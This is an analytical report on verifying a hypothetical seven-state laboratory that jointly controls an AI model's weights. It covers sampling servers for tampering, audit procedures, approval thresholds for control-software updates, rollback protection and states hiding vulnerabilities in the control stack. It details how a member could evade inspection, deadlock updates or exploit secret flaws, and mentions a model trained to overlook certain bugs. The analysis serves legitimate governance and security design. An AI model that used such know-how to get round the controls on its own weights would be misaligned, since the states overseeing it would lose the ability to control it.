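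The hosts' instructions partly caused the outcome, but a real host would probably behave in much the same way. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that the two sides need long discussions and probably several visits before inspections begin, and that a cooperative host helps a great deal. Only agreed, unambiguous procedures protect the inspectors if the host later becomes less cooperative. A separate dismantlement exercise that the United States and the United Kingdom ran in 2010 and 2011 showed that participants' trust in the process could easily be disrupted, according to FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

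### How many servers to inspect

Suppose somebody has altered 25 of the 1,250 servers, and the inspectors examine 150 at random. They leave 1,100 unexamined, so the first altered server has an 1,100 in 1,250 chance of escaping. If it does, the second has a 1,099 in 1,249 chance, and so on:

```
chance of missing all 25 = 1100/1250 × 1099/1249 × … × 1076/1226
                         ≈ 0.04
```

The inspectors therefore have about a 96% chance of finding at least one altered server. The chance drops quickly when fewer servers have been altered.

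| Altered servers | Chance that inspecting 150 finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 25 | 96% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 5 | 47% |
| 1 | 12% |

The inspectors would have to examine 1,188 servers, nearly all of them, to have a 95% chance of finding a single altered one. If they examined a new random sample every quarter, they would have a 40% chance of finding it within a year and a 95% chance within six years. All these figures assume that an inspector who examines an altered server notices the change.

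Harack and colleagues warn that random inspection cannot protect a system that a single altered device can defeat. The laboratory's key servers pose this risk, because a compromised server could release the whole key or a share of it. There are only a few key servers, so inspectors should examine all of them at every visit.

The states can inspect a sample of the ordinary servers instead of all of them. Sampling works well against a scheme that needs many machines, such as a secret training run, but badly against theft, because a thief needs only one server. The states would have to rely on other protections against theft, including a full inspection at installation, a seal on every enclosure and limits on how fast data can leave the building.

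The time inspections take makes the compromise hard to avoid. If a pair of inspectors needs two hours per server, five pairs working six hours a day can examine 150 servers in ten days. Examining all 1,250 would take 83 working days. A full inspection is feasible once, while the servers are arriving in batches, but not every quarter.

### An audit of the site

No one has inspected a joint laboratory of this kind, so the numbers below are suggestions for the invented one.

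1. The other states give A 24 hours' notice of a visit but do not say which servers they will examine. From then on, no equipment leaves the building. The inspectors draw the sample after they arrive, so A has no time to restore the chosen machines. Both sides contribute a sealed random number to the draw, so neither can steer it.
2. The team has twelve members from at least four states, including ten who examine servers in mixed pairs. State A can reject names when the states draw up the list of inspectors, but not on the day. Its staff escort the team throughout, as hosts do in nuclear inspections.
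3. The team may enter the server hall, the spare-parts store, the loading bay and the cable ducts. It may also question technicians about the repair log, within a scope agreed beforehand. State A may cover unrelated equipment, but the inspectors can still measure and weigh it.
4. The inspectors leave their telephones outside and use only jointly approved instruments, which stay on site under joint seal between visits.
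5. Both sides keep a copy of every photograph and report, and put a hash of each in the transparency log. If the inspectors remove a suspicious part, both sides seal the bag, and a laboratory that both accept opens it with both present.
6. Before leaving, the team writes down one of three results for each server: passed, failed or not examined. State A can add comments but cannot change the result. If A refused access to a server, the team must not record it as passed.
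7. While a result is in dispute, the other states withhold their key shares from that server. A panel without members from A or the state that raised the complaint reports within fourteen days. If the dispute concerns a key server, the states replace it first and argue afterwards.

The states also need a way to request an extra visit, known in arms-control treaties as a challenge inspection, when they suspect a breach. Harack and colleagues note that a state can abuse such inspections to enter a place that interests it for other reasons. A request should therefore name the suspected breach and cover only the laboratory's site.

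### Whether inspection exposes secrets

State A could object that foreign inspectors will learn its guards' routines and the layout of its building. The designer in state B will worry about its chips. All seven states have reason to worry about the model, because an inspection gives every member the physical access that only A had before. An inspector could try to smuggle in the cheap equipment needed for the October 2025 attack.

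The usual solution is for the host to plan in advance what inspectors may see and how they may see it. In the 2010 exercise, Britain protected its secrets this way, but the Norwegian inspectors could not do their job. Norway and the United Kingdom suggest that hosts ask why each fact is secret. For example, a state might disclose some details of a building's physical protection and change its security arrangements to compensate.

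Managed access should be easier in the laboratory than in a warhead plant, because a server can be almost free of secrets when it is off, while a warhead's design is secret even in storage. The model's weights are encrypted on disk, so state A can shut a server down, wait for the data in its memory to fade and then let the inspectors open it. MacArthur and colleagues similarly recommend that measuring equipment store nothing sensitive once the power is off.

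Shutting down a machine destroys evidence of an intruder who changed only the program in memory. Before shutting it down, inspectors should therefore take a fresh attestation report and any available measurements of the running software, with the enclosure still closed. The instruments they use at this stage also need limits. Harack and colleagues cite evidence that sampling an AI chip's power use 1,000 times a second can reveal data from it, even when the chip is running in its protected mode. A meter that reports only an hourly average would be much safer, and both sides could check that it does nothing more.

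## Approving and installing a software update

Seals, attestation and the transparency log protect a version of the control stack that the states have already approved. A harmful change in the next version could pass these checks, because the states would have approved that version too. The states therefore need rules for who must approve an update and how the old version stops running.

No group of states has updated jointly controlled AI software, so this section proposes a procedure for the invented laboratory. Parts of it come from systems already in use, and the rules on expiry come mainly from the flexHEG proposal.

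### From version 4 to version 5

Suppose a faulty network driver in version 4 crashes a few servers every week, and the developer has written a fix.

1. Day 1: The developer proposes version 5. The proposal gives the source hash, the reason for the update and a list of the components that changed.
2. Days 1 to 28: Each state's reviewers read the differences between the two versions and run their own tests. They look especially for changes that the stated reason doesn't explain.
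3. Days 29 to 35: The seven states rebuild the program, compare sealed hashes and investigate any mismatch.
4. Days 36 to 42: The states sign the manifest for a trial on 25 named servers.
5. Days 43 to 45: The manifest and signatures go into the log, and the waiting period runs.
6. Days 46 to 52: State A installs version 5 on the 25 servers, which run a dummy model first and the real one later.
7. Days 53 to 57: The states sign a second approval, and state A updates the other 1,225 servers at 245 a day.
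8. Days 58 to 60: Each state's verifier requests a fresh report from every server. Servers awaiting repair must update before they receive another key share. The states then withdraw version 4's manifest, and the verifiers stop accepting it.

The first two steps follow *An Architecture for Decentralised Deployment and Operation of Blockchain Applications* (2026), which describes a design for organisations that share a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly. In that design, each proposal points to an exact state of the source code. Each organisation tests that code privately, including with its own internal systems, before it votes. An approved change takes effect only after a delay, so that anyone who objects can withdraw their money first. State F has no money to withdraw, but it can use the delay to set its key server to refuse version 5.

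A signature on the manifest doesn't prove that anybody read the code. *Defining DLT Immutability* (2025) surveyed people who run blockchain computers. One respondent said their team doesn't verify the code, partly because they don't understand it well enough. Another said the source is sometimes released only a few hours before an upgrade. A third reviews the code about 90% of the time and refuses upgrades that come without source. These few answers don't show how common each habit is, but governments could easily fall into the worse ones. The seven states could require each state to log what its reviewers read and tested when it signs. They could also combine small repairs into one release so there are fewer updates to approve, since another respondent complained that people get tired of constant votes and give up.

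Tezos, a blockchain, also separates the trial from the final approval. According to *SoK* (2022), a survey of blockchain governance, its users vote first on whether to test a proposal and later on whether to adopt it, and then get time to prepare their machines. In the laboratory, a trial on 25 servers has about a 93% chance of including an affected server if a fault affects one server in ten, but only a 22% chance if it affects one in a hundred. Because the trial can miss rare faults, State A should stop the wider installation if crashes increase after any day's batch.

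The last steps resemble updates in the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), Microsoft software that lets several organisations govern a service on machines whose operators they don't trust. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) explains that a new machine can join only if its measurement is on a list that the member organisations control by vote. Microsoft's *Code Upgrade* tells members to add the new measurement, upgrade the live service, and remove the old measurement after the upgrade succeeds. Under the default rules, accepting a new measurement also cancels every other open proposal. This would suit the laboratory too, because votes cast with version 4 in mind may make no sense under version 5.

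Howard and colleagues report that Microsoft's cloud services used CCF in production. Microsoft is retiring one of those services, Managed CCF, and recommends that customers move to another, Azure confidential ledger. CCF is therefore good evidence that joint updates can work technically, but weaker evidence that many organisations want to manage them.

Versions 4 and 5 are both valid while version 5 is being installed. The states should set a withdrawal date for version 4 when they approve version 5. Otherwise, servers could keep running version 4 until somebody remembers to remove it.

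### The flexHEG approval rules

FlexHEG chips might belong to rival states and have to enforce shared rules without anyone watching. Aarne and Petrie propose a basic set of update rules for them:

- Every designated approver must sign each change. The approvers would probably be major states or blocs, whose public keys go into the guarantee processor during assembly.
- Each version has a limited lifetime, for example three months. If nobody installs a newer version in time, the chip locks.
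- If the approvers cannot agree on a new version, a smaller group can extend the old one. This might take a majority of approvers or just one.

Requiring unanimous approval prevents a group from imposing rules on one member, but it doesn't make anyone install the update they agreed to. If each version expires, members have to install the next one to keep their chips working, but a single approver could then disable every chip by refusing to sign the update. Allowing the old version's expiry date to be extended removes that threat.

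Aarne and Petrie suggest lifetimes of about a month for the first versions, which are most likely to have bugs, and longer lifetimes for later versions. A six-month lifetime would be more practical than a three-month one, because the laboratory's routine update takes 60 days and three months would leave the states only about a month between updates.

In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), whom Petrie and colleagues credit with the original concept, wants devices to accept new policies as often as every ten minutes so that governments can respond to an AI catastrophe. Seven governments might be able to sign a changed setting that quickly if they had people on duty, but they could not review and rebuild a new program in that time.

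### Unanimity or k-of-n approval

A state that expects to be outvoted has the strongest reason to want unanimous approval. Aarne and Petrie warn that under k-of-n approval, a controlling group could slow down a type of chip used mainly by one state, perhaps to force that state to share its technology. They expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason. A veto would help state F just as much, but larger members may be reluctant to give it one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one vote.

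The main drawback of unanimity is that it makes new restrictions hard to pass. Each one needs the signature of the member least worried about the risk, who in effect decides how cautious everyone is. Adding approvers makes this worse and slows every decision. A state can also trade its signature for unrelated concessions, or withhold it to keep a secret flaw from being fixed.

With k-of-n approval, where at least k of the n states must agree, one state can't approve or install an update alone. States might accept this rule if none of them knows who will be in the minority. It takes n − k + 1 states to block a change.

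| Rule | States that can block a change | Changes it might suit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-of-7 | 1 | Members' public keys, approval thresholds and the software on the key servers | One state holds out for concessions |
| 5-of-7 | 3 | Software on the 1,250 model servers, and extending an old version | Five states overrule two |
| 4-of-7 | 4 | Settings within a range that all seven have fixed, such as the limit on outgoing data | A bare majority disrupts the others' work |

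The allocation in the table is a judgement, but earlier work also proposes several thresholds. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a supermajority for updates to the whole system and a smaller majority for changes to a setting within a specified range.

### Changing the approval rule itself

Updating any software on the key servers must require as many signatures as changing the policy file. Suppose that changing the policy file takes seven signatures, but updating the key-release program takes only five. Five states could then approve a program that ignores the policy file. Software updates on the model servers don't need the higher threshold, because five states can already approve running, copying or training the model.

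Requiring all seven states to sign an update would not fully prevent five of them from acting without the other two. Any five hold enough shares to rebuild the decryption key, and they could reprogram their own key servers to release those shares. If state A were one of the five, they would also have the encrypted weights. Under the unanimity rule, this would be an open breach of the agreement instead of a valid vote. To make it mathematically impossible for five states to decrypt the model, the states would have to split the key so that rebuilding it takes more than five shares.

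In CCF, members write a "constitution", a program that lists the possible decisions and the votes each one needs. The default version accepts any proposal with more than half the votes, including a proposal to replace the constitution. With seven members, four could therefore exclude the other three from all future decisions. Howard and colleagues note that members can add vetoes or set different thresholds for different decisions, but they have to do so before a majority decides to act against the minority.

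Unanimity is also vulnerable to accidents. Howard and colleagues warn that CCF's members can no longer make decisions if too many of them lose their keys. Under a 7-of-7 rule, losing one key is enough to block every decision. Each state should register a spare key in advance, and the servers must count a state's two keys as one vote.

The states could also permanently rule out some changes. Dalrymple wants a quorum to be able to change the quorum, but he also wants updates that irreversibly exclude certain future policies. For example, an update could prevent any later version from releasing the key with fewer than five approvals. Aarne and Petrie consider such limits technically difficult, and a broad principle such as "no future rule may disadvantage a particular state" is hard to express in code. A minimum number of signatures is easier to define, but the states could never lower it, even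 if three members left the project.

### When two approvals conflict

Suppose some states approve a version 6 that limits training, while others approve a version 6 without the limit. As with the log's witnesses, the two groups can overlap. If k of the n states sign one version and m sign the other, at least k + m − n must have signed both.

| First approval | Conflicting approval | States that must have signed both |
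|---|---|---|
| 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 3 |
| 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 |
| 7 of 7 for a new version | 1 of 7 to extend the old one | 1 |
| 7 of 7 for a new version | 5 of 7 to extend the old one | 5 |

An honest state would not sign two conflicting versions. If an update needs five of the seven states' signatures, two dishonest states cannot get both versions approved, because a third state would also have to sign both. If it needs only four, one dishonest state can get both approved when the other six are split evenly, by giving each side its fourth signature.

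Computer scientists often use a general form of this rule. If a group has 3f + 1 members and a decision needs 2f + 1 signatures, any two decisions share at least f + 1 signers, so f dishonest members cannot get two conflicting decisions approved. With f = 2, five of seven members must sign. *Protecting the Integrity of IoT Sensor Data and Firmware* (2022) proposes the 2f + 1 threshold for changing the membership of a consortium that oversees smart meters.

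*TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that manages protected machines of several types and assumes the same limit on dishonest members. The prototype removes a machine as soon as cryptographic evidence proves that it made conflicting statements. States would want an inquiry first, because a thief using a stolen key would leave the same evidence.

An extension that requires only one signature offers almost no protection. Suppose all seven states sign a stricter version 6, and state A secretly signs an extension of version 5 for some of its machines. The only state that has signed both documents is A, which is cheating. Aarne and Petrie point out that a device running on such an extension cannot detect that the states have agreed on an update.

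They suggest three remedies, which states could combine:

- An extension could need more signatures. But if there are three approvers and an extension needs two, any two can threaten to let the system lock unless the third makes concessions.
- Devices could attest which version they have loaded. This doesn't help with devices that the owner claims to have lost.
- Each approver's signing key could sit inside a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting documents. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

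*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adds that a signature proves that a state signed an update, but proving that it did not sign one would probably take evidence from every device that holds its key. The laboratory can have its servers reject any extension that is not in the transparency log, so that F doesn't need to know what A signed in private. F's verifier can also refuse to release a share to a server running the old version.

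Five signatures would be a sensible threshold for an extension. Three states can already stop the laboratory by withholding their key shares, so requiring five signatures gives nobody a new veto. Requiring only four would achieve little, since those four states would still need a fifth key share whenever a server restarted.

### Stopping old versions from running

Rollback protection stops a machine from returning to an older version of its software. The machine keeps a version number in secure memory and will not start software with a lower one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes combining rollback protection with firmware that allows only approved uses of an AI chip, such as training models that an international authority has accepted. Without rollback protection, the owner could reinstall the earlier, unrestricted firmware.

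Rollback protection does not force anyone to install the new version. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that delays installation until the others have updated, and is then the only one still able to break the new rules. Rollback protection can also leave honest users stuck with a faulty version. If the servers have raised their stored version number to 5 and version 5 then proves faulty, they cannot go back to version 4. The developer has to reissue the old code as version 6, and the states have to approve it. The servers should therefore raise the number only at the end of the installation.

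Setting a minimum version number limits how long an owner can delay an update. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes chips that need a regular licence specifying the oldest version they may run. A chip stops working if it runs an older version or goes too long without a new licence. Licences can arrive over a one-way link, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. If licences last three months, an owner can ignore an update for up to three months. In the laboratory, each server's hourly authorisation renewal could include the minimum version number, which would reduce the maximum delay to an hour.

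An owner may also claim that a machine no longer exists. Aarne and Petrie give the example of chips reported lost in transit that are really in a secret data centre. If state A reports that a fire has destroyed ten servers, the other states should immediately remove their processors from the register so that those processors cannot obtain another key share. Inspectors should still ask to see the remains, because a server that already holds the decrypted model can keep running it without another share if somebody has disabled its renewal check.

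Expiry works even if a machine never receives another message, but it needs a reliable clock. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that if a chip measures time by counting its own operating cycles, the owner can leave it idle and save permitted time for later.

The greater danger is a deadlock in which the states cannot agree on a new version or an extension, and everything stops. A deadlock would hurt some states less than others. Aarne and Petrie worry that an approver that has secretly found a way round the restrictions on its own chips could refuse to sign any update, disabling everyone else's chips. In the laboratory, a state that had already stolen a copy of the model would lose little from a shutdown. Some people might still accept the risk of deadlock because they think AI development should go ahead only with the consent of all the major parties.

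A restricted fallback mode would make a deadlock less harmful. An expired machine could still do small computations or run models the approvers had already accepted as safe, instead of locking completely. The laboratory might allow the model to keep answering approved types of question while blocking all copying and training. Aarne and Petrie think a fallback mode would be very hard to build into early flexHEG devices.

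The fallback's most serious weakness is that nobody can force users to patch it, because it protects them only if nobody can take it away. If state A finds a flaw in the fallback mode, it needs only two allies to block both the next version and an extension. The servers then switch to the flawed mode, and A can exploit it. The laboratory would do better with a very simple fallback in which each server erases its key and leaves the weights encrypted on disk. The members would be unable to use the model until they agreed, but an attacker would have much less to exploit.

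### What The Update Framework offers

The Update Framework (TUF), in development since 2009, is an open specification for protecting software updates. It is designed to limit the damage when attackers steal some signing keys by giving different keys different roles. Each role can require signatures from several keys.

| Role | What it signs | Laboratory equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys trusted for each role | The members' keys in the policy file |
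| Targets | The hashes of approved files | The release manifest |
| Snapshot | The current version numbers of the targets documents | A list of manifests that belong together |
| Timestamp | A short, frequently renewed statement identifying the latest snapshot | A daily statement that version 5 is still current |

The timestamp key has to be online because a computer uses it automatically, so it is the easiest to steal. A thief with only that key cannot approve a malicious program and can at most hide new versions until other signed documents expire. The root keys stay offline because it is nearly impossible to recover safely if enough of them are stolen.

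*Security*, from The Update Framework (TUF), states that trust should expire unless somebody renews it. This guards against a freeze attack, in which an attacker keeps presenting the old version as the latest. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular renewals by far the most controversial part of TUF, because they address a fairly narrow threat. That threat is central for the laboratory because state A controls the servers' network and could block update notices.

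TUF also covers fast-forward attacks, which rollback protection makes possible. An intruder signs a document with an enormous version number, and every genuine update then looks out of date. TUF recovers by replacing the affected keys and deleting the stored records. A server whose hardware never lets its version number fall could not recover this way. The laboratory can avoid the problem by accepting only the next version number in sequence, as TUF does for root documents.

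Changing the root keys requires enough signatures under both the old rule and the new one. Suppose the laboratory admits an eighth state and moves from 5-of-7 to 6-of-8. The new root document must then have at least five signatures from the old list of keys and six from the new one. A server that has been offline for a year has to check each intermediate root document in order, following the chain from the keys it first trusted.

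These safeguards protect against stolen keys but do not address disputes between the keys' rightful owners. If the root threshold is five, TUF will accept the removal of F and G as an ordinary change of keys. TUF counts each key once but does not check whether two keys belong to the same state. The software that uses TUF has to install updates and respond to errors itself. If the members fail to agree on version 6 and the old documents expire, TUF will report a possible freeze attack, just as it would if state A were hiding an approved version 6 from the servers.

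## When a member keeps a vulnerability secret

An update can only repair a flaw that somebody has reported. Every member state can read the control stack's source code, so each is well placed to find flaws. But a state that reports a flaw gives up a secret way to bypass the agreement.

No joint laboratory has faced this problem yet, so the evidence comes from studies of vulnerabilities that others have kept secret, from national disclosure rules and from the flexHEG proposal.

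### What a secret flaw is worth

The value of a flaw depends on who finds it. Suppose a flaw lets anyone who administers a server read its protected memory. State A administers all 1,250 servers, so it could use the flaw the day it found it. State F would have to break into A's network first, so it has good reason to report the flaw before A finds it. With a different flaw, one that a malformed request from any capital can trigger, any of the seven states that finds it has a reason to keep it secret.

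A state may also want to keep a flaw secret for reasons unrelated to the laboratory. The control stack will probably include Linux and commercial firmware, which also run on millions of other computers. An intelligence agency that reports a flaw in this software loses its access to those computers too. Governments pay a lot for such access. RAND estimates that keeping at least five cyber weapons working would cost $125 million to $375 million over five years, or roughly $0.4 million to $1.3 million a month for each.

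The worst case is the deadlock described earlier, in which a state secretly frees its own chips and then refuses to sign everyone else's updates. Aarne and Petrie model when a breach like this would benefit one of two rival blocs. They give continued cooperation a value of 1, winning an unrestricted AI race 1.5, and losing it 0. They also assume a 10% chance that the race ends in a catastrophe worth 0 to both sides. Under these assumptions, a bloc gains from breaking the agreement only if its chance of winning is above 74%. If the other side can detect a breach and respond quickly, that chance should stay nearer 50%. A firmware flaw that frees thousands of chips at once could push it much higher, because the rival's chips would still be restricted. The values are illustrative, and the 74% threshold is sensitive to how much a state values winning.

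### A simple model of the decision

Let u be the benefit to state A of keeping a flaw secret for one more month, r the chance that a rival finds it during that month, and L the loss to A if that happens. Secrecy pays as long as:

```
u > rL
```

Suppose L is 50 times u. A then gains from secrecy while r is below one in 50, or 2% a month.

| Monthly chance of rediscovery (r) | Expected monthly loss | Chance that the flaw stays secret for a year | Better choice for A |
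|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25u | 94% | Keep it |
| 1% | 0.5u | 89% | Keep it |
| 2% | 1u | 78% | Either |
| 5% | 2.5u | 54% | Report it |
| 10% | 5u | 28% | Report it |

A considers only its own loss. If each of the seven states would lose 50u when a rival stole the model, the group would lose 350u in total and would want A to report the flaw once r passed about 0.3%. When r is between 0.3% and 2%, A keeps secret a flaw that the group needs to repair.

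The model leaves out several things:

- A may need the flaw only once. If it can copy the weights in a night, the whole benefit comes at once and later rediscovery hardly matters. A could even report the flaw the next morning and take the credit.
- A rival that finds the flaw may report it instead of using it. A then loses its advantage but suffers no attack.
- Somebody may steal the secret. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the US National Security Agency, and the WannaCry attack used one of them.
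- A has to guess r, which changes over time.

### Estimates from before AI-assisted discovery

A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that has no public fix. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of such flaws) dating from 2002 to 2016. They estimated that an exploit survives for 6.9 years on average after somebody first discovers the flaw. A quarter last less than about 18 months, and another quarter last more than nine and a half years.

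In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the stockpile. That is about 0.5% a month, which is below A's threshold of 2%, so A would keep its flaw. The survival figures imply a faster rate, about 1.6% a month over the first 18 months, but A would still keep it. Both rates are probably too low for a contest between states, because they leave out any rival that found the same flaw and kept it secret. Ablon and Bogart suggest that outsiders found few of the same flaws because people looking for flaws to exploit search in different places, and with different methods, from people looking for flaws to publish.

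Other estimates from the same year were higher. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and found that 12.7% had more than one independent discoverer, including 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android. *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) acknowledged two mistakes in the July version, so these figures come from the October revision. They are shares of a collection over different periods, so they can't simply replace r in the model.

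An exploit seller quoted in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* estimated that exploits last about one year on average. That would make r about 8%, and A should report. The estimate may be close for traded exploits, because those in RAND's collection from outside suppliers lasted only 1.4 years on average.

### How AI changes the chance of rediscovery

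All these estimates predate AI systems that can find flaws without human help. *SoK*, a November 2026 preprint by Lbath, Suri and colleagues, counted 89,749 public vulnerability records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Fewer than 3% of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder, but most records don't name any tool.

Linux developers have seen the change. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2026), the developer Willy Tarreau said that reports to the kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day in early 2026. He said that two people now reported the same bug every day, which had never happened before. According to *Dirty Frag, Copy Fail, Fragnesia*, Christopher Robinson of the security foundation OpenSSF estimated that roughly 30% of reported Linux security bugs were duplicates. Tom's Hardware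 reports that Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, concluded that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret". In October 2026, three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, and someone tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date.

None of these figures measures r. They describe flaws that people reported, and Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List* quotes Torvalds blaming the duplicates on "different people finding the same things with the same tools". A flaw that those tools miss would not appear among the duplicates.

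Controlled tests suggest that such flaws exist. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three other models three attempts at each of six bugs linked to Anthropic's Mythos. GPT-5.5 found the right bug in 5 of 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in one and Kimi K2 in none. GPT-5.5's attempts cost about $3.40 each, so a state could afford thousands, but repetition may not help with a bug the model consistently overlooks. *HoF-Bench* (2026) reports that models could rediscover most of the flaws an AI system had found earlier, though no single run found them all. Repeated runs helped, and using different models helped more because they missed different flaws. That test made the task easier by giving the models the files that contained the flaws. In *MobileCybench* (2026), AI agents found 19 of 24 known flaws in mobile apps.

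r has probably risen sharply for flaws that widely available models can find, and much less for the rest. State A can tell the two kinds apart by running every model it has on the source code. It can then report the secret flaws that the models find and keep the others secret. A later model may find some of the flaws that A kept, but A can repeat the test whenever a new model comes out.

A may also lose little by reporting a flaw if it can easily find another. *X.js* (2026) found that 45% of the year's security advisories for packages in Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs, concerned a type of flaw that developers had already patched in the same package. The share had not exceeded 10% in any year up to 2024. A could therefore build a reputation for honesty by reporting many flaws while still keeping one secret.

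### Who has the strongest models

Unequal access matters most when experts have already examined the software closely, as the states want for the control stack. Lbath and colleagues judged that only systems restricted to selected partners had reached expert accuracy on code that people had audited for years. Outside firms assessed 1,752 of Mythos Preview's findings and confirmed 90.6% of them.

That advantage may not last long. Four months after Mythos Preview became available to partners, Z.ai released GLM 5.3, which anyone can download. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM 5.3 produced working exploits in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. Across twelve security benchmarks, downloadable models were about eight months behind.

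Suppose state B's government gets a new model six months before the other members. For flaws that only this model can find, r is close to zero for six months and then jumps. B's best plan is to use each flaw during those months and report it just before the others get the model. The reports would make B look like a cooperative member with excellent researchers.

This kind of head start could become official policy. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a US executive order of June 2026 that provides for a voluntary government preview of models that meet a classified threshold, before any other trusted partner sees them. The Mythos 5 cut-off that month showed that foreign users could also lose access entirely. RUSI adds that tools and skilled operators matter as well as the model, so F could close part of the gap by investing in its own engineers.

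### What national rules require

A duty to tell all seven states about a flaw would have to coexist with national rules written for other purposes.

| Rules | Who must report | Who learns first | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) | Federal agencies that learn of an unpublished flaw | The agency, then a board of other agencies | The board can decide to keep the flaw secret |
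| China's 2021 rules on vulnerabilities in network products | Companies that make the products | The maker, then the industry ministry within two days | What the state does with the report before a fix exists |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products, when somebody is exploiting a flaw | The maker, then a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours | Flaws that nobody has yet exploited, and flaws that governments find |

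The VEP weighs a flaw's value for spying against its risk to the public. How often others rediscover flaws is central to that decision. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reasons that if rediscovery is rare and flaws last for years, even a board acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose. Herr, whose figures for rediscovery are higher, argued in CyberScoop that agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine each decision more strictly. According to Pindrop, critics complain that agencies have room to avoid the process. The VEP is also a government policy rather than a law, so a US administration could make an exception for the laboratory. But the VEP's charter allows for restrictions under agreements with foreign partners, and a member could claim that it had learned of a flaw from an ally and promised to say nothing.

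China's rules could conflict with a duty to tell all members, because they forbid giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. A company in a state with such a law might commit an offence by telling F, unless the law treated the laboratory as the maker.

The EU act creates nearly the opposite problem, because states outside the partnership could learn of a flaw before F does. The act doesn't stop a company from telling the laboratory, but the national response team normally passes the company's report to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is sold. Products made exclusively for national security or defence are exempt, an exemption that might cover the key-release program but not an ordinary network card. The act's reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026.

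The treaty should therefore require each state to change any conflicting law before it receives its key share. The treaty should also apply to companies, because the chip designer in state B will normally hear about flaws in its processors before any government does.

### Remedies

Simultaneous disclosure would stop any member from getting a head start on a reported flaw. The finder would send an encrypted report to all seven members, then release the decryption key to them all at once. The duty to disclose should cover everything known to a state's intelligence agencies and contractors, or the state could hide flaws with them. Because the members are also the most likely attackers, the finder should first send a warning that names only the affected component. The states could then withhold key shares from the exposed servers before the finder reveals the details. Servers that already have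 the decrypted model would also have to stop.

Joint searches raise r directly. If the seven states use the same models and computing budget, and their search has a 30% chance of finding a given flaw each quarter, r is about 11% a month. In the example, that is high enough to make secrecy a bad choice. The states should use several models, since each misses different flaws, and plant known flaws in a test copy to measure how many the search finds. This test would also help them notice if the state supplying the best model had trained it to ignore certain bugs. The jointly held model may be the strongest available to all seven, but using it would expose it to the weaknesses in its own restraints. The states should run that search on isolated machines, if at all.

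The overlap between independent searches roughly indicates how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 30 flaws, another finds 20, and 12 are the same. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%, so its 20 flaws are perhaps 40% of the total. That suggests about 50 flaws in total, of which the teams have found 38. The true number is probably higher if both teams use similar models, because they will tend to miss the same flaws. If A's team repeatedly reports far fewer flaws than others with the same tools, the other members have reason to ask questions, but this doesn't prove that A is hoarding flaws.

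Rewards for reporting flaws attract more outside researchers, and the number of potential searchers is growing. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 credited finders in 2026, up from 3,987 in 2025. But no plausible reward would persuade state A to sell a flaw that opens the model. The laboratory would also need staff to deal with the reports. Only about 5% of the reports to curl, a widely used download tool, were valid in 2025. Repairs can also lag far behind valid reports. Outside maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws that large search programs sent them in bulk. Lbath and colleagues recommend paying for review and repairs more than for further findings.

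Independent implementations would make each flaw less useful to a state that keeps it secret. If separate teams write three key-release programs, three states can use the first and two states can use each of the others. A flaw in one program then exposes at most three key shares, and State A would still be one short of the five it needs after adding its own. With only two programs, one used by four states and the other by three, A could take four shares from the larger group and add its own to reach five. Even with three programs, A and B could reach five together by stealing three shares through a flaw in a program neither of them uses and adding their own two.

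That calculation assumes that the programs don't share mistakes. In one benchmark cited by Lbath and colleagues, three versions written by AI achieved only 43% of the gain expected from independent versions. Separate key-release programs also don't protect the 1,250 model servers, which hold the decrypted weights.

The other states can catch a state that has exploited a vulnerability it kept secret by searching their logs. Once somebody reports a flaw, all seven states search old requests, attestation reports and network records for signs of an earlier attack. Every capital needs its own copy of these records, made before the flaw was reported, or state A could delete the evidence. A search cannot find an attack that left no trace, or show that a state knew about a flaw but never used it.

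Penalties add another cost to secrecy. If q is the monthly chance that the others prove A hid the flaw, and P is the penalty, secrecy pays only while:

```
u > rL + qP
```

With r at 0.5% and L at 50u, the expected loss from rediscovery is 0.25u, so the expected penalty must exceed 0.75u. If q is also 0.5%, P must be more than 150u, three times the loss from a rival's attack. Such a penalty may be hard to impose on the state that hosts the machines. It could also discourage late but honest reports, so the states could offer amnesty to a member that admits it reported late, unless it used the flaw. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught breaking an agreement could accept more intrusive inspections for a time to rebuild trust, which may be more realistic than expelling the host.

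### Why no inspection can prove that a state knows of no flaw

Inspectors can count servers and compare seals with photographs, but they cannot rule out that a member is keeping a software flaw secret. To do so, they would have to search every intelligence agency, contractor and private laptop in the country, which no state would allow. Even that search would miss a flaw that someone remembered but never wrote down.

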